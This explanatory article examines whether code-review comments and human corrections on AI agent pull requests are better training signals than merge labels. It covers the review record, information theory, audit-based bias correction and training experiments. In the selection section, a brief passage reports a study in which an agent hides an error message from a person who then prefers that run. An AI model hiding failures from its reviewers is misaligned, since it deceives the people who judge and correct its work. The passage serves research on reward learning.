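# Code review comments and human corrections as training signals for coding models

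## How code review works and what record it leaves

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it joins the shared code. Teams mostly do this through a website such as GitHub, where a programmer submits the proposed change as a pull request (PR). Other people read the patch, which is the set of lines the PR would add and remove, and comment on it. The patch often changes in response, and eventually somebody either merges it into the project or closes the PR without merging. Some patches now come from AI coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to edit files, run tests and open the PR with little human help. A PR whose first version came from such an agent is an agent PR.

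Reviews of agent PRs interest people who train coding models because a reviewer who finds a fault often writes down what is wrong, somebody often repairs it, and the website saves both the comment and the repair. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's reviewers write millions of comments a year, and that the author of a change spends an average of about 60 minutes of active work getting it from review to submission. It would be expensive to hire professional engineers to produce that much annotation, but code review produces it as a by-product.

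The simplest signal in the review record is the merge label, which records whether a PR was merged. Comments and corrections hold more than this one bit of information, but they also reflect the tastes, shortcuts and house rules of the people who wrote them. How much more informative and more biased are they than the merge label?

### One pull request, from first patch to merge

An invented case makes the parts easier to see. An agent gets the task of reading a network timeout from a program's settings, with 30 seconds as the default. It opens a PR with this function:

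```python
def get_timeout(cfg):
    return cfg.get("timeout") or 30
```

In Python, `or` evaluates to its right-hand side whenever the left-hand side counts as false. A missing setting counts as false, so it correctly gets the 30-second default. But zero also counts as false, and in this project a timeout of 0 means "no timeout", so a user who sets 0 gets a 30-second limit instead. The code looks fine, and it passes any test that uses only a missing value and a value of 10.

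A reviewer spots the problem and writes one comment on the `return` line: "0 means no timeout in our config. This turns it into 30." According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, anyone with read access to a repository (a project's store of code and history) can review and comment, which on a public project means almost everyone.

A reviewer's comment, a written remark usually attached to particular lines, is the most detailed item in the record. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request review comments*, a manual for writing programs that download the data, lists what the site stores: the text, the writer, the file and line, the surrounding piece of the patch, the times of writing and last update, and, for a reply, the comment it answers. The site also stores the original commit, a saved set of changes, so someone collecting data years later can reconstruct the code the reviewer saw.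 Accounts with the right permission can edit or delete comments, so a dataset may lack remarks that shaped the patch.

The reviewer could also have typed the replacement lines herself. GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* describes these suggested changes, which the PR's author can apply directly from the comment. They are the cleanest source of comment-patch pairs, training examples that join a review comment to the code change made in response, because the comment and the edit arrive together. On a PR written by an agent, an ordinary comment can also work as an instruction. GitHub advises reviewers of PRs by Copilot, its own agent, to submit their comments in one batch, because otherwise Copilot may start working on individual comments before the review is finished.

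When submitting a review, the reviewer chooses to comment, approve or request changes. GitHub saves that decision with the reviewer's summary, the time, the commit reviewed and the reviewer's relation to the project (such as owner, collaborator or outsider). According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, nobody can delete a submitted review, but its summary can still be edited.

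In this case nobody waits for the agent. A maintainer of the project pushes a fix-up commit, a commit that someone adds to a PR after its first version and before the merge:

```python
def read_timeout(cfg):
    value = cfg.get("timeout")
    if value is None:
        value = 30
    log.info("timeout: %s", value)
    return value
```

The commit makes three changes. It tests for `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, so that 0 stays 0. This is a genuine correction, an edit that repairs a failure to do what the task asked. It renames the function because the project begins such names with `read_` by convention. It also adds a log line that nobody requested. This is a scope change, an edit that adds or removes work the agent was never asked to do.

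Fewer people can edit the code in a pull request than can comment on it. Pushing commits to somebody else's pull request requires write access to its branch. According to GitHub's *Allowing changes to a pull request branch created from a fork*, an outside contributor who works in a fork, a personal copy of the repository, can decide whether the project's maintainers may add commits. If the contributor refuses, a maintainer who wants the code changed has to ask in a comment, so the data will contain a comment where it might have contained an edit.

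GitHub's *Resolving reviews* recommends opening a separate issue (a ticket for later work) for feedback outside a PR's scope, which would have kept the log line out. Busy maintainers don't always do this, and a commit has no field that distinguishes a repair from an afterthought. Google's internal tools keep a more detailed record. Frömmgen and colleagues describe a system that takes a snapshot at every file save, typically every 30 seconds, so the three edits might at least appear one after another there, instead of all together as they do on GitHub.

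The maintainer then marks the thread (the comment and its replies) as resolved, which can be done whether or not the code changed. Only the person who opened the PR or someone with write access can do this, so an outside reviewer can't resolve a thread they started, even though the author of the criticised code can. For each thread, GitHub's GraphQL API reference lists fields for whether it is resolved, who resolved it, and whether newer changes have made it outdated. It lists no field for why the thread was resolved or which commit addressed the comment. Anyone who wants to connect the reviewer's comment to the `None` test has to infer the connection from line numbers, times and content.

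GitHub reported in *New tools to discover and resolve pull request conversations (beta)* (2021) that half of review conversations were still unresolved when the pull request was merged. At the same time, it introduced an optional rule that blocks merging until every conversation is resolved. Such rules vary by project, and by default they don't bind administrators, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

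The reviewer looks again and approves. The agent could not have done this for itself, since GitHub's *About pull request reviews* bars authors from approving their own PRs. Her approval refers to the patch as it stood at that moment. If the maintainer had pushed the log line an hour later, the approval would still have counted in many projects, because cancelling stale approvals is another optional setting. (What an approval says about the code is a murky matter even when it is fresh.)

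The last step is the merge, which requires write permission. The project chooses how much history to keep in its main branch. A merge commit preserves every commit from the PR, while a squash merge combines them into one. GitHub's *Pull request merges* recommends squashing for branches with "many small fixup commits", but these are the PRs whose history would interest someone building training data. GitHub lists as a disadvantage that the main branch no longer shows when someone made a particular change or who wrote the squashed commits. A dataset builder who reads only the main branch of a squashing project will find `read_timeout` in its final form, with no sign that it began with a bug or that two authors wrote it. They would have to look for that history on the PR's own page.

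### What a merge label keeps and what it loses

The timeout PR has a merge label of 1, which means little more than that the project took in some version of the change. GitHub also marks a PR as merged if the same commits reach the main branch through another PR, whether or not the first PR met the project's rules.

The label does not record that the agent's version was wrong. Of the information lost, this matters most for training, because the label applies to the whole PR, and the code changed before it was merged. If a training set attaches the 1 to the agent's first version, it includes a buggy function as a positive example. Attaching the 1 to the merged version avoids that error but credits the agent with a human's repair. Neither option preserves the reviewer's explanation or the location of the fault.

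Developers often revise PRs before merging them. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 PRs made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 open-source projects in the spring of 2025. Maintainers merged 475 of them (83.8%), and 45.1% of the merged PRs were revised first. Merge labels alone don't distinguish those roughly 214 revised PRs from the 261 merged unchanged. Coding agents have changed since then, and the share may have too. The share also doesn't measure how many PRs had bugs, because people revise patches for many reasons. Among comparable PRs that the same developers made without the agent, 41.5% of the merged ones were also revised first.

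A label of 0 is also ambiguous, because correct code can receive it. Watanabe and colleagues found that agent PRs were rejected mostly because of the project's circumstances, such as a competing solution or the size of the PR, rather than flaws in the code. Google's engineers also abandon some changes because smaller ones have replaced them.

The full record contains much of what the label omits, including the agent's version, the reviewer's comment, the line it refers to, the repaired version and the names of everyone involved. It does not show whether each edit was a genuine correction, a convention or a scope change, so someone has to judge that afterwards. The reviewer's comment helps with only one of the three edits, because the rename and the log line came without explanation.

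### Three ways to train on the record

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on pairs of inputs and target outputs, making each token (a word or fragment of a word) of the target more probable. The timeout PR yields a comment-patch pair in which the input is the agent's function and the reviewer's comment, and the target is the maintainer's edit. Google's engineers built their examples in much the same form. Another option is to leave out the comment and use the original task as input and the merged function as target. Both versions train on every token of the target, so the model learns the log line along with the `None` test. With enough pairs like this one, it would learn to add extra logging in response to a complaint about zero.

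Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same task, with one marked as better. Here the maintainer's function is the better output and the agent's is the worse one. Training raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this uses the faulty version directly, which is attractive when the fault is as small as one `or`. But the two versions differ in three ways, and the pair doesn't show which difference is the reason for the preference, so a model could rank this pair correctly just by learning to prefer functions with log lines.

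In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, each attempt gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Merge labels (1 for merged, 0 for closed) belong to PRs that people have already reviewed, so they can't score a fresh attempt. The developer needs a way to score new code, such as a second model trained to predict what reviewers accept, or a test derived from the review comment. For example, a test could check that the function returns 0 when given a setting of 0. The test is much the cleaner option because it checks the point the reviewer raised and is unaffected by logging. However, it has to call the function by a specific name. If it calls `read_timeout`, an agent that doesn't know the naming convention and picks another name gets no reward, even if its function is correct.

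### What review is for

Some of this awkwardness arises because code review records were not designed to be training data. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than expected and more about sharing knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and finding alternative solutions.

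Google's review procedure serves several of these purposes. Frömmgen and colleagues list vetting of design and function, engineering checks such as whether the tests cover enough behavior, and a separate "readability" sign-off meant to spread good practice and hold everyone to one style guide. The comments therefore vary. A reviewer may write "typo!" or ask whether a field can ever be null. That question contains no instruction, but the code's author is expected to find out and to add a check if the answer is yes. The timeout comment is also indirect, because it gives a fact about the settings and leaves the reader to work out the fix.

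Reviewers also look for different things depending on their role. *Modern Code Review* examined the motives for code review at Google, using 12 interviews, 44 survey responses and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. According to reading notes on the paper from Alastair Reid's website, project leads are expected to educate and maintain norms, other team members to educate and prevent accidents, readability reviewers to maintain norms, and other teams to act as gatekeepers. A readability reviewer might have passed over the `or` in `get_timeout` and objected only to the name. GitHub would have stored her comment in the same fields as the one about the zero, which record her relation to the project but not what she was checking for.

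## Theory: how much a comment or correction can add to a merge decision

Information theory puts an exact ceiling on what a merge label can carry. The entropy of a label is the average uncertainty it removes, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a label that equals 1 with probability *p*, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

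If maintainers merged every PR, the label would have zero entropy and nobody would learn anything from it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) started from 11,048 closed agent PRs in GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. The PRs come from AIDev, a public dataset of work by five coding agents, mostly from the first seven months of 2025. Maintainers merged 6,774 of the 11,048, so *p* is 0.613 and each label carries about 0.96 bit. Together, the labels would compress to about 1.3 kilobytes, less than a page of plain text.

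Even that overstates how much one can learn about the code from the label. The relevant measure is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In an invented population, 20% of patches are faulty, and maintainers merge 35% of the faulty ones and 68% of the sound ones, which makes 61% overall, as in the real sample. Without the label, the uncertainty about whether a patch is faulty is *H*(0.2), or 0.72 bit. Learning the label removes about 0.05 bit of that. Nearly all of the label's 0.96 bit reflects other influences on the merge decision.

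In real projects, merge decisions depend on much more than whether the code works. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected PRs by hand and found clear failures by the agent, such as failing tests, in only 35.7%. Workflow reasons such as duplication or inactivity accounted for 31.2%, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Factors other than correctness also affect which PRs are merged. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict whether a PR gets merged. Tests that went from failing to passing were among the best predictors that a program can check. The best predictors that need a reader were a message that explains the change, a clear structure with links to issues, and a single purpose. These are good habits, but a PR that follows them can still contain a bug.

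### Why the full record can't hold less

The merge label is one field of the full record. Write *Q* for the quality of the patch, *R* for the record and *M* for the label. Anyone who has *R* can read off *M*, so the information splits into two parts:

*I*(*Q*; *R*) = *I*(*Q*; *M*) + *I*(*Q*; *R* | *M*)

The last term is the information about quality that the rest of the record adds once the label is known. It can't be negative, so the record holds at least as much information about quality as the label does. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which no computation on data can add information about what the data describe.

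The inequality does not determine how large the extra term is. The reviewer's comment on the timeout function, "0 means no timeout in our config. This turns it into 30.", takes 448 bits to store as plain text. Most of those bits encode English spelling, and a comment asking for a log line could be just as long. Much of the rest may concern style, scope or the person writing. Spangher and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained models directly on texts and human judgments. In software tasks, 8% to 28% of the shared preference that these models could predict was not captured by any criterion the researchers could state. To get figures they trusted, they first had to screen out features such as length and time of posting, which can predict a judgment without measuring quality.

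Still, there are good reasons to train on the written comments. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that reducing written feedback to a single number discards most of it. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculated how much harder this can make learning. In their example, a learner must find a hidden solution of *L* steps, with |*S*| possible choices at each step. They measure difficulty as, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which each one could still surprise the learner. The table gives the difficulty for four kinds of feedback, with the nearest equivalent in code review and the value for ten choices and five steps (ignoring constant factors).

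| Feedback | Nearest equivalent in review | Difficulty grows as | Ten choices, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | Merge label | \|*S*\|^*L* | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | Comment on a line | \|*S*\| × *L* | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | Suggested change | *L* | 5 |
| The whole solution | Corrected patch | constant | 1 |

With only a pass or fail, the learner has to try whole combinations. Once it knows where the first mistake is, it can work on one step at a time, and a correction removes the need to search within each step. Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, feedback that distinguishes between different rewards is never harder to learn from than the rewards themselves.

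The equivalents in the second column are loose. A merge label is a poor substitute for "every step is right", and the learner in the theory chooses its own attempts and gets feedback on each, whereas an archive of old reviews is fixed. The proof also assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that individual comments may be noisy but, on average, the true account of the task fits them at least as well as any other account. If a project's reviewers complain about names and overlook crashes, the account that good code is well-named code fits their comments better than the true one does, and a learner that follows the comments faithfully will learn the wrong account.

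### Noise, bias and what an audit can repair

In the earlier invented population, 20% of patches are faulty. A developer tries to estimate that share by counting the patches people edited. People edit 70% of the faulty patches, but they also edit 30% of the sound ones because they prefer another name or want a log line. Out of 1,000 patches, they edit 140 faulty and 240 sound ones, so the developer's estimate is 38%.

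Noise is the part of the error that varies from sample to sample. Its typical size, the standard error, is 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 patches and 0.15 with 100,000. Bias is the gap between the estimate of 38% and the true rate of 20%. More data does not reduce this gap, so the developer becomes very confident in an estimate that is almost twice as high as it should be. Individual labels are also wrong. Of the 380 edited patches, 240 had no fault, so a dataset that treats every edit as a repair mislabels most of them. Another 60 faulty patches went unedited and would enter the same dataset as good code.

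An audit can remove the bias. Someone examines a sample of patches carefully, decides which are faulty, and works out how often people edited each kind. The true share then follows:

fault rate = (share edited − edit rate of sound patches) / (edit rate of faulty patches − edit rate of sound patches)

Here that is (38 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 20%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, since these graders make the same two kinds of error.

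The formula requires the two edit rates, which have to be estimated from an audit. An audit of 100 patches would find about 20 faulty ones and 80 sound ones, which is too few to estimate the rates precisely, and the corrected estimate would have a standard error of about 11 points. Counting the faulty patches in the same audit gives the same 20% with a standard error of 4 points. The formula would need about 820 audited patches to match that precision, even with unlimited edit records.

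So the correction makes sense mainly when the rates come from an earlier, larger audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing old rates assumes the judge's error rates stay the same, and a project's habits can easily change. If a new style guide raises the edit rate of sound patches from 30% to 35%, people edit 42% of all patches, and the old rates turn this into a fault rate of 30%, so a small change in taste looks like a large drop in the agent's skill. The correction also becomes unstable when the two rates are close. If people edited 50% of faulty patches and 40% of sound ones, an audit of 100 would leave a standard error of roughly 50 points, and the estimate would be useless.

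It is better to keep the audited labels and use the edit records to make estimates from them more precise. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) proves a limit on how much this can help. With error-free audits and unlimited records, each audited label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the records and the truth, and no unbiased method can guarantee more. For the edit records above, ρ is 0.33, so 100 audited labels are worth about 112. When Chaganty and colleagues tried the method on automatic summaries and answers to questions, it saved 7% to 13% of the labelling cost.

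These sums let us compare the signals directly. The last row of the next table assumes that someone reads the comments and edits and picks out the genuine corrections, with a few mistakes. All the rates are invented.

| Signal | Faulty patches flagged | Sound patches flagged | Information about faults | Worth of 100 audited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR closed without merging | 65% | 32% | 0.05 bit | 108 |
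| Patch edited | 70% | 30% | 0.08 bit | 112 |
| Edit identified as a genuine correction | 65% | 5% | 0.24 bit | 169 |

On these numbers, knowing only that someone made an edit is barely better than knowing the merge label. The improvement comes from knowing why they made it, so a comment beside the edit adds a lot.

Edits can be less noisy than opinions. Chaganty and colleagues asked some crowd workers to rate summaries on a scale and others to fix them. The amount of fixing varied about a third as much from worker to worker as the ratings did. However, those workers all had the same task of improving the writing, while maintainers can edit code for other purposes, such as adding a log line, so their edits may vary more.

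### Where selection enters

A single edit rate combines the effects of several steps. A fault becomes a training example with a repair only if the PR gets a reviewer, the reviewer notices the fault and mentions or fixes it, and somebody corrects the PR instead of closing it. If 700 of 1,000 faulty patches get a human reviewer, the reviewers notice half of the faults and raise 80% of those, and 60% of the resulting PRs get corrected, the record contains 168 repairs.

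Losing 832 examples at random would matter little, but losing some kinds of fault more often than others would skew the dataset. Suppose that wrong error messages are as common as race conditions, in which two parts of a program access the same data in the wrong order. Reviewers notice 80% of the wrong messages and 10% of the race conditions. With everything else equal, the dataset contains eight repaired messages for every repaired race condition. If a PR with a race condition is also half as likely to be corrected instead of closed, because the repair is hard, the ratio becomes sixteen to one. A dataset builder who knew these probabilities could give the race conditions more weight, but weighting can't make up for a kind of fault that reviewers never notice, because the dataset has no examples of it.

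Selection starts with who gets reviewed. Peralta and colleagues dropped 1,249 of their 11,048 PRs because no human had commented on them. Then comes the question of what a reviewer can see, which is usually the patch and some test results, and seldom the program running under load. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this limit mathematically. If people see everything that happened, enough comparisons between pairs of outcomes reveal what they want, up to a constant that makes no difference. If they see only part of it, some ambiguity can remain however many comparisons they make. In one of their examples, an agent installing software hides an error message, and the person prefers that run to an honest one. (Training a model against such reviewers creates further trouble.)

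Whether a reviewer mentions a fault depends on their time and patience, and a PR closed without comment provides no correction or explanation. The corrections are therefore likely to include many patches that were nearly right but few faults serious enough to get a whole PR rejected.

The selection also differs between agents. Among 364 merged PRs that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 28 contained commits by a reviewer and 28 contained revisions by the agent after feedback. Copilot and Devin had written 43% of the 364 merged PRs but 54 of those 56. OpenAI's Codex had written 167 of the merged PRs and only one of the 56. A model trained on these corrections would learn almost entirely from the mistakes of two agents. Peralta and colleagues suspect that the projects' own review practices explain much of the difference, so it would be rash to conclude that Codex made fewer mistakes. (Their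 15.4% is far below the 45.1% of merged Claude Code PRs that Watanabe and colleagues found revised, partly because it counts only revisions with a visible reviewer behind them.)

### Reviews as evidence about a hidden objective

One response to all this is to stop treating a review as a verdict and to treat it as a clue. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, developed this idea for robots. A person wants something that the robot can't observe directly, which they represent as a hidden reward *r*. Whatever the person does is a choice from a set of options, and a "grounding function" translates each option into robot behavior, so that the reward can score it. People choose better options more often, but not always:

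P(choice | *r*) = exp(β × *r*(choice)) / sum over all options of exp(β × *r*(option))

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. The person chooses at random when β is zero and perfectly when it is very high. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which rewards would explain the choice.

In the timeout PR, the maintainer preferred her version of the function to the agent's. Let β be 2, and suppose the project cares about handling zero correctly, so that her version is worth 1 and the agent's 0. The formula then gives an 88% chance that she picks hers. If the project cared about none of the differences between the versions, the chance would be 50%, so her choice is 1.76 times as likely under the first explanation. But the chance is also 88% if the project cares about log lines instead, so the formula can't distinguish these two explanations any better than preference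 training could.

The reviewer's comment about zero can distinguish the two explanations. In the formalism, a comment represents all the behaviors consistent with it. This one fits every patch that leaves 0 unchanged, with or without a log line, so it supports the first explanation and provides no evidence for or against the second. This seems to be the clearest theoretical argument for keeping comments and edits together.

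The framework's assumptions are shaky in code review, though, because applying it requires knowing which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes paying more for fewer peanuts. Similarly, when a reviewer approves a patch without noticing its race condition, the approval doesn't show that she preferred it to a safe version. And when a maintainer comments only because she lacks permission to push, her comment doesn't show that she thought the problem too small to fix herself.

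The harm depends on the case. Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots on small grids with lava to avoid, and found that a wrong option set typically did no harm. Some errors cancelled out on average, provided the person would have made the same choice from either set. The worst results came when the person had never considered the best option, because the robot could then infer the opposite of the truth. Overlooked bugs look like those cases, although a grid with lava is very different from a code base.

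The simplest method in Jeon and colleagues' paper for combining signals multiplies their probabilities, which is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward is known. Signals in a pull request are rarely independent in this way. The maintainer edits the line because the reviewer complained about it, and the reviewer approves because the maintainer edited it. Counting the complaint, the edit and the approval as separate evidence, each worth 1.76 to 1, would give odds of about 5.5 to 1, even though all three come from one observation about zero.

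Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails when people can choose among several kinds of feedback, and they suggest treating the choice itself as evidence. If a maintainer could have closed a PR but repaired it instead, she presumably thought it worth saving. In their simulations, a robot that reasoned this way learned more from the same feedback. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, the robot drew wrong conclusions from the choice. Code review falls between these two cases, since maintainers do choose how to respond, but often for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code, such as a duplicate PR or a busy week.

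Effort is the other complication. Jeon and colleagues mention in a footnote that people may weigh the reward against the effort involved, and that the model could be extended to include effort. This extension seems essential for code review. If a better name is worth 0.2 to a reviewer but the effort of asking for it subtracts 0.3, she will stay silent. Under a model without a term for effort, her silence would mean that she likes the name as it is.

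## Training experiments with reviewers' written comments

Comments have a theoretical advantage over merge labels, but it is hard to show in an experiment. Methods that train on comments usually also run tests, discard failed attempts or use a stronger model, and each of these can improve a coding model by itself. The obvious control is to replace the comments with unrelated ones, or remove them, and keep the rest of the method the same. Few researchers have done this, so readers often have to infer indirectly what the comments contributed.

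### From comment to revised code

The most direct way to use a comment in training is to pair it with the patch that followed, with the revised code as the target. Such pairs are hard to find because GitHub doesn't link comments to the commits that address them. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) looked for comments on a block of changed lines where a later commit in the same PR changed those lines again. They assumed that the comment had led to the change, and saved the earlier code, the comment and the later code together. They dropped cases in which one comment preceded several revisions, or several comments preceded one.

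The timeout PR would pass this rule, and the target would include the log line that the reviewer didn't request. A second comment on the same lines, asking for the `read_` prefix, would have accounted for more of the edit, but the rule would then have excluded the example.

Li and colleagues trained their model, CodeReviewer, in two stages. The first stage used about 6.8 million blocks of changed code from popular GitHub projects, 2.5 million of them with comments. The model was trained to restore hidden lines of code, hidden words in comments and the marks that distinguish added lines from deleted ones, and to write the comment that a block had received. The second stage used about 150,000 comment-patch pairs. Li and colleagues then tested the model on about 13,000 pairs from other projects, counting an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the developer's revision. CodeReviewer was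 correct on 30.3% of the pairs. CodeT5, the model of about the same size from which it started, was correct on 24.4% after training on the same pairs without the first stage.

Exact matching is a harsh standard. A model that fixed only the handling of zero in `get_timeout` would get no credit, because the maintainer also renamed the function and added logging. The usual alternative, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. It is too lenient, because returning the submitted code unchanged scores 58.8 out of 100 on this test, compared with 82.6 for CodeReviewer.

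We can't tell from either measure how much the comments helped, because every model in the comparison received them and none of the paper's five research questions covers a run without them. The closest experiment is on a different task, predicting whether a block of code would draw a comment. Leaving out both comment exercises from the first stage lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 73.4%, while leaving out the restoration of hidden code lowered it to 72.8%. Restoring hidden code therefore helped more on this task, but a task with no comment in its input may not be a fair test of learning from comments.

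One of the paper's own examples shows why the missing control matters. A developer had written a condition that asks whether a progress window is showing and only afterwards whether the window exists. The reviewer asked to flip the two checks. CodeReviewer swapped them correctly, while CodeT5 changed the "and" between them to "or". But a competent programmer would spot this fault without help, and so might a model. The timeout comment is different, since nothing in the function tells a reader that 0 means "no timeout" in this project. An average over thousands of pairs mixes comments that supply missing facts with comments that a good model could do without. (Google and Meta have built comment-patch datasets of their own for tools that their engineers use.)

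### Cleaning the comments

The rule for finding pairs is only a guess about cause and effect, and many comments are poor training material even when the guess is right. A comment such as "Why do we need this?" may be a fair question, but it doesn't help a model write the answer. To have people rate generated comments, Li and colleagues drew 300 random examples and hand-picked 100 in which both the code change and the original comment were of high quality.

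Data quality has since become a topic of its own, with papers such as *Too Noisy to Learn* (2025) and *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026). *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (Lin, 2024) proposed training methods that treat a reviewer's past experience of writing and reviewing code as a sign of the comment's quality. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) instead uses a language model to assess the text, and compares curated comments with the originals as training data for both writing comments and revising code. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) sets out criteria for a good comment, including clarity, conciseness and civility, and cites earlier experiments in which filtering out noisy data significantly improved models that summarize code.

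Cleaning can mean deleting bad comments or rewriting them. If a filter only deletes comments, any improvement still comes from reviewers' words. But if a language model expands "typo!" into a sentence that names the misspelled variable and gives the correct spelling, it adds information the reviewer didn't write, so any improvement comes partly from that model.

Filtering also removes useful comments. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 mined comments are useful, and that a filter keeps 85% of the useful ones and 30% of the rest (these figures are invented). The filtered set has 630 comments, of which 510, or 81%, are useful, up from 60%. But the 90 useful comments it removed are unlikely to be a random sample. A filter that looks for clear instructions will tend to drop comments like "0 means no timeout in our config", which contains no instruction. Civility is also an odd criterion for this purpose.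 It matters for a model that will write comments to people, but a rude comment about a race condition is still good evidence that the problem exists.

### From critique to tested solution

Paying people to write the feedback avoids most of this noise. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, did so and then used tests to check the result. They worked with CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and a benchmark called MBPP, which consists of 974 short Python exercises with three tests each. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback, has four steps:

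1. The model attempts each exercise 30 times, and the researchers select the exercises on which every attempt fails.
2. A paid annotator picks one of the failed programs and explains what is wrong with it and how to fix it.
3. A second copy of the model, trained to apply feedback, rewrites the program 30 times. The researchers keep one rewrite that passes the tests, if there is one.
4. The original model trains on the exercise and the passing rewrite, without seeing the feedback.

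The second copy was trained on only 44 examples, each with a failed program, the feedback and the annotator's fix. It then produced at least one passing rewrite for 61% of 128 further exercises, which gave 78 examples for the last step. The table compares the final model with others that Chen and colleagues trained, all tested on 100 exercises they had set aside. They also asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, to write feedback and apply it.

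| Training examples | Success on one attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The benchmark's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Annotators' fixes | 33% | 68% |
| Rewrites guided by annotators' feedback | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's feedback and rewrites, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's feedback and rewrites, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

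Passing the tests can't fully explain the result, because training on the benchmark's own solutions, which are also correct, lowered the single-attempt success rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned more easily from code that resembled its own. The annotators had instructions to change as little as possible, so both their fixes and the guided rewrites stayed close to the model's original code, whereas more of the benchmark's solutions were in a style the model was unlikely to produce.

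On this account, the model improves mainly by training on small, correct repairs to its own mistakes. The annotators' fixes supplied these directly and produced seven of the ten points of improvement without any model having to read feedback. The remaining three points are three exercises in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that feedback teaches more than demonstrations therefore rests much more on the comparison with the benchmark's solutions than on the comparison with human repairs.

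There is better evidence that the words helped produce the repairs. Before training the second copy, Chen and colleagues gave the original model failed programs with either the right feedback or feedback written for a different exercise. Within ten attempts, it repaired 13.8% of the programs with the right feedback and 4.0% with the wrong feedback. CodeReviewer had no such control. But Chen and colleagues didn't train a final model on passing rewrites made with the wrong feedback, or with none. With 30 attempts per program and tests to choose among them, some rewrites would pass anyway, and we don't know how good a final model trained on those would have been.

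Ordinary review comments also may not work as well. The annotators' feedback averaged 69 words, and the researchers checked that it was correct. On average, an annotator took 27 minutes and earned $23 for one example with its fix. The timeout comment has 12 words, and nobody checked it. The annotators were also told to choose failures that looked easy to correct, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the agent submits. The rewrites passed less often when one piece of feedback covered several bugs, and the researchers suggest splitting such feedback into steps.

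InstructGPT's feedback was worse than the annotators'. In a sample of 50 pieces, 14% incorrectly described the model's code as needing no changes and 8% were irrelevant. Raising the number of exercises to 200 didn't close the gap. But Chen and colleagues expected model-written feedback to match human feedback as models improved, and most later experiments rely on model-written feedback.

### From comment to reward

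An old comment isn't enough on its own to score a model's new attempts. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) presents CoRAL, a system that trains a model to write review comments by scoring each comment on the edit it leads to. One copy of CodeLlama-7B, an open model from Meta, reads a patch and writes a comment. A second copy follows the comment and edits the code. CoRAL then compares this edit with the developer's real revision, using CrystalBLEU, a variant of BLEU designed for code. A closer match earns a higher reward. CoRAL subtracts a penalty if the writing drifts too far from that of the starting model, because the model could otherwise drift into meaningless text that happens to score well.

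The data were 176,616 review rounds from the collection that Li and colleagues published. After ordinary fine-tuning, the generated comments had a median BLEU of 7.05 against the reviewers' own. Rewarding similarity in meaning to the reviewer's comment raised this to 7.68, and rewarding the edit raised it to 8.67. This is surprising because the edit reward doesn't use the reviewer's comment, yet it brought the wording closer to the reviewer's than the similarity reward did. The revision evidently contains a good deal of information about what the reviewer asked for.

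All these BLEU scores are very low, but this is due more to the metric than to the quality of the comments, since two reviewers can make the same point in different words. When OpenAI's o3-mini judged CoRAL's comments against the fine-tuned model's, it chose CoRAL's in 70% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 25%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues judged 100 pairs themselves and agreed with o3-mini on 76.

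CoRAL runs no tests, so the gain can't have come from filtering out code that fails them. But the reward doesn't distinguish genuine corrections from the other changes people make in a revision. In the timeout PR, a comment that asked for the new name and the log line would predict two of the maintainer's three changes, so it might well score higher than the comment about zero, which predicts one.

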